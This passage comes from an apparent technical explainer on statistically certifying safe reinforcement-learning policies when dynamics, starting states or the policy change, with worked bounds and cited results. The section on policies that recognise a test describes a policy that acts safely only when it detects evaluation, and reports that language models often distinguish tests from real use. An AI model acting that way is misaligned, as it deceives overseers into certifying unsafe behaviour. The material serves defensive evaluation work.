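The linear bound instead adds another ε/2 at every step, so its total for the misplaced probability eventually exceeds 100%. The difference between the two bounds hardly matters for small shifts, but it grows with the horizon.

| Discount γ | Linear bound, shift of 0.001 | Exact worst case, shift of 0.001 | Largest shift that keeps the change below 0.01 |
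|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 0.0495 | 0.0472 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0.3331 | 0.00002 |

In the worst case, the system never leaves a harmless state during the test, but after the change each step has a 0.0005 chance of wrecking it permanently. An operator would have to watch about 6,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wreck. Because the bound is exact, better analysis can't tighten it without further information about the system. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator.

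Most changes do less damage. In the two-state problem, for example, errors do not persist. A 7% increase in both hazard rates is still enough to raise the even mix's cost from 0.0472 to just over the limit of 0.05. The always-slow policy would stay within the limit even if its hazard rate were more than five times as high.

### Testing under changed conditions

If the operator knows which physical properties may change, the tester can repeat the test for several values of each. GS and colleagues set the mass and friction of a simulated car to 75%, 100% and 125% of their normal values and run 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. With the lighter car, a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, failed in 19.3% of episodes at low friction and 20.0% at normal friction, almost always by exceeding the safety budget. The upper bounds on its failure rate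 were 20.3% and 20.9%, far above the permitted 5%. A policy that passed all nine tests would be certified for those nine settings, but not automatically for the values between them.

The tester could instead draw the conditions at random and certify performance over their distribution. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* does this for new tasks from the same distribution and leaves transfer from simulation to reality for future work.

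Another approach is to add noise to the transitions during training, but this does not replace a test. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, by Prashant and Easwaran (2026), compares it with a more targeted method. They first train a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes and use 1,000 sampled trajectories to compute lower and upper bounds on its probability of violating a safety constraint, with δ = 0.001. A neural network trained on the states encountered so far then generates similar states in the region where a strict and a lenient estimate of the safe states disagree. The policy trains for another 100,000 episodes from starting states that tend to lead to that region.

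| Training in the second phase | Ant (a four-legged robot) | CartPole (balancing a pole) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after the first phase) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| PPO with Gaussian noise in the transitions | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
| Generated scenarios | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Training with noise gave a higher upper bound than ordinary training in both tasks, while the generated scenarios lowered it substantially. However, the noise was added only during training. The bounds assume that the sampled trajectories represent those in deployment, which Prashant and Easwaran call a "trivial" assumption. If the kernel changes, this assumption fails, and the bounds do not show how any of these policies would then perform.

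*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes treatment, across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on new patients. Adding a shield, which uses a learned model to filter out unsafe actions, increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13–14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

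Adding a shield to a policy creates a new policy, so the old certificate does not cover it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore certifies the combined controller using new trajectories, with starting states drawn from the deployment distribution.

### Starting states, hidden variables and unrecorded harm

The expected cost is an average over starting states, so it is easy to calculate how it changes with their proportions. The even mix has a cost of 0.0472 from N and 0.142 from H, and exceeds the limit if more than 3% of episodes start in H. For the always-slow policy, that threshold is about 41%. If the tester bounds the cost from each starting state separately, and all these bounds hold simultaneously, the operator can later calculate a bound for any mixture of those states.

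Ni and Kamgarpour measure the distance between two tasks as the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting distributions or transition rows. For probabilities, they use half the total absolute difference. Extending Lobel and Parr's argument to the starting distribution shows that, at γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.001 can change the normalised cost by up to 0.092, and the transitions alone can account for 0.090 of this. Monitoring with limited data should therefore usually focus on the transitions.

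A variable missing from the state can make a certificate wrong even if nothing changes after the test. Suppose the first visit to H damages the system and doubles both hazard rates for the rest of the episode, but the state does not record the damage. A tester who samples transitions from an undamaged simulator will calculate a cost of 0.0472 for the even mix, while its true cost is 0.060. More samples from that simulator would make the tester more confident in 0.0472 without correcting the error.

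Averaging costs over fresh episodes would give the right answer, because it does not require the next state to depend only on the current state and action. Deployment logs would also show the problem, since the chance of entering H would be 5.5% per move before the first visit and 11% afterwards. Adding a "damaged" flag to the state would make the model correct again.

Unrecorded harm is harder to find because the log is wrong. If a sensor detects only 90% of visits to H, the even mix has a recorded cost of 0.0425. A tester who knows the detection rate can compare the upper bound with 0.045 instead of 0.05. To estimate the rate, someone has to find the visits in a random sample of episodes without using the sensor. If the cost function omits a type of harm, only evidence from outside the log can reveal it.

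### A changed policy

Retraining changes which states the policy visits, so the old test data no longer represent its behaviour. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) updates a controller in rounds and adds an offset to the previous round's safety threshold to account for this change. The offset depends on a bound on how much the update can change the safety score of a trajectory from any given starting state. An operator needs some knowledge of the system to justify this bound.

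Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, need only the action probabilities. They start with a base policy π₀ whose probability of violating a safety property is at most ε₀, according to a test. If the new policy π never makes any action more than α times as likely as π₀ does, then over T steps

$$\Pr(\text{violation under }\pi)\le\varepsilon_0\,\alpha^T.$$

The proof compares the two policies one trajectory at a time. As with importance weights, only the action probabilities differ, and each can grow by at most a factor of α. Every trajectory, including every unsafe one, is therefore at most α^T times as likely under the new policy. If α varies by step, the product of the per-step values replaces α^T.

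With a base rate of 0.001 and α = 1.05, the bound is about 0.011 over 50 steps and 0.13 over 100. After 142 steps it exceeds 1 and becomes useless. A ratio of 1.05 is a small change that would let the even mix choose "fast" 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

If the test of the base policy gives a correct ε₀, the bound holds for every policy within the ratio limit. An operator can therefore try many of these policies and choose the best without dividing δ among them. The policy must satisfy the limit in every state, which would be difficult to check for a neural network. Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit while the policy runs, replacing its action distribution at each step with the closest one that the limit permits.

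They tested the bound on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes of the base policy gave ε₀ = 0.009. They then ran 1,000 episodes at each of several values of α for two new policies. One had learned to drive straight to the goal, ignoring the hazard, and the other had trained under the ratio limit.

| Ratio α | Bound from the ratio | Upper bound from 1,000 test episodes |
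|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | About 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | About 0.025 |
| 1.25 | About 1 | About 0.025 |
| 100, trained under the limit | No use | About 0.025 |

By α = 1.25, the ratio bound is about 40 times the bound from the test episodes. Even the bound from the test episodes mostly reflects the small sample, because 1,000 episodes without a violation would give 0.016 at the confidence level used for the base policy. At α = 100, the policy trained without regard for the hazard was much less safe, and its average path crossed the hazard. The ratio bound also allowed little improvement over the base policy. At α = 1.12, the bound was already 0.1, but successful episodes were only about 2% shorter than with the base policy.

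Cloete and colleagues explain that the bound is loose because it multiplies the probability of every trajectory by α^T, although real probabilities must still sum to 1. They say it is exact only when the two policies are the same, but it can also be exact when they differ. Suppose an accident happens only after ten fast moves in a row. A policy that goes fast half the time has a 0.00098 chance of an accident, and one that goes fast 52.5% of the time has a 0.00159 chance. The second chance is exactly 1.05¹⁰ times the first, which is the most the bound allows. Tightening the bound therefore requires some knowledge of how accidents happen.

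The theorem also covers changes to the starting states and transitions, as long as none of their probabilities grows by more than a known factor. It cannot handle a failure that was impossible in the test, because the ratio of deployment to test probability would be infinite. Lobel and Parr's bound does allow for such failures. An action that the base policy never takes also makes the ratio infinite, so the theorem cannot cover any change to a deterministic base policy.

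### Policies that can recognise a test

A policy may behave differently in tests than in deployment even if its software is unchanged. Suppose a policy always goes slow when it detects a test, at a cost of 0.0089, and always goes fast otherwise, at a cost of 0.0826. If it detects 80% of tests, its average test cost is 0.024, well under the limit of 0.05, but its cost in deployment is 0.0826. The test average doesn't estimate the deployment cost because the test episodes, although independent, are not draws from the policy's deployed behaviour.

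Any cue that lets the policy recognise a test is part of its input, so the state should include that cue. Test and deployment episodes then start in different states, and the occupancy measure from testing contains no information about states that occur only in deployment.

Language models can often tell testing from deployment. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The transcripts included conversations and coding sessions in which a model acted as an agent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores measure how well models recognise an evaluation when asked, but not whether they behave differently because of it.

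Making tests more realistic removes only those signs of testing that the tester has thought of. Collecting evidence from a limited, supervised deployment is safer. If the tester waits until episodes have ended and then picks at random which to review, the policy cannot detect in advance which ones will be reviewed. It may still detect the supervision itself, so the reviews should continue after the supervision is relaxed.

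### When to withdraw a certificate

A certificate should lapse when any of these events occurs:

- Someone retrains the policy, compresses its network, adds a shield or changes how it selects actions. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the deployed software with that of the tested version detects most such changes.
- The equipment, site or group of users changes. Maintenance and deployment records should trigger a review before the system runs again.
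- Episodes start in states that the test did not cover. The system can check this at the start of each episode.
- Transition frequencies leave the range that the certificate allows. Prediction errors provide a similar warning in continuous systems.
- A sensor or the definition of cost changes, or an independent check finds harm that the log missed.
- The cost in deployment is significantly above the limit.

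*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a method that tracks prediction errors by predicting the next state and continually adjusting a region around the prediction so that the true state falls outside it only at a chosen rate. The region should widen if the environment changes or a hidden variable starts to matter, so an operator could use the widening as an alarm.

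To monitor the cost, the tester can reverse the betting test described earlier. Before each deployed episode, the tester draws a random step from a geometric distribution, then records the cost X at that step. The tester multiplies the stake by 1+λ(X−b), so the stake grows when X exceeds b. If the stake reaches 20, the tester withdraws the certificate. The probability of a false alarm is at most 5% as long as the expected cost stays within the limit.

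With the best λ for each case, this test typically takes about 320 episodes to detect a cost of 0.0826, but about 12,000 to detect 0.055. The stake also shrinks while the policy is safe. If the even mix runs for 1,000 episodes before switching to always fast, the alarm typically comes about 1,300 episodes after the switch instead of 320. The tester should therefore restart the bet regularly and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

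Monitoring the actions can detect this switch much sooner. Under the even mix, the chance that ten given moves in N are all fast is about one in 1,000, so ten fast moves in a row at the start of an episode are strong evidence that the policy's behaviour has changed.

After an alarm, the operator needs a fallback that is still safe under the new conditions. The always-slow policy is a good choice if the hazard rates have risen moderately, but not if most episodes now start in H. The verdict on the original policy goes back to "unresolved" until a new test covers the conditions in which that policy will run.
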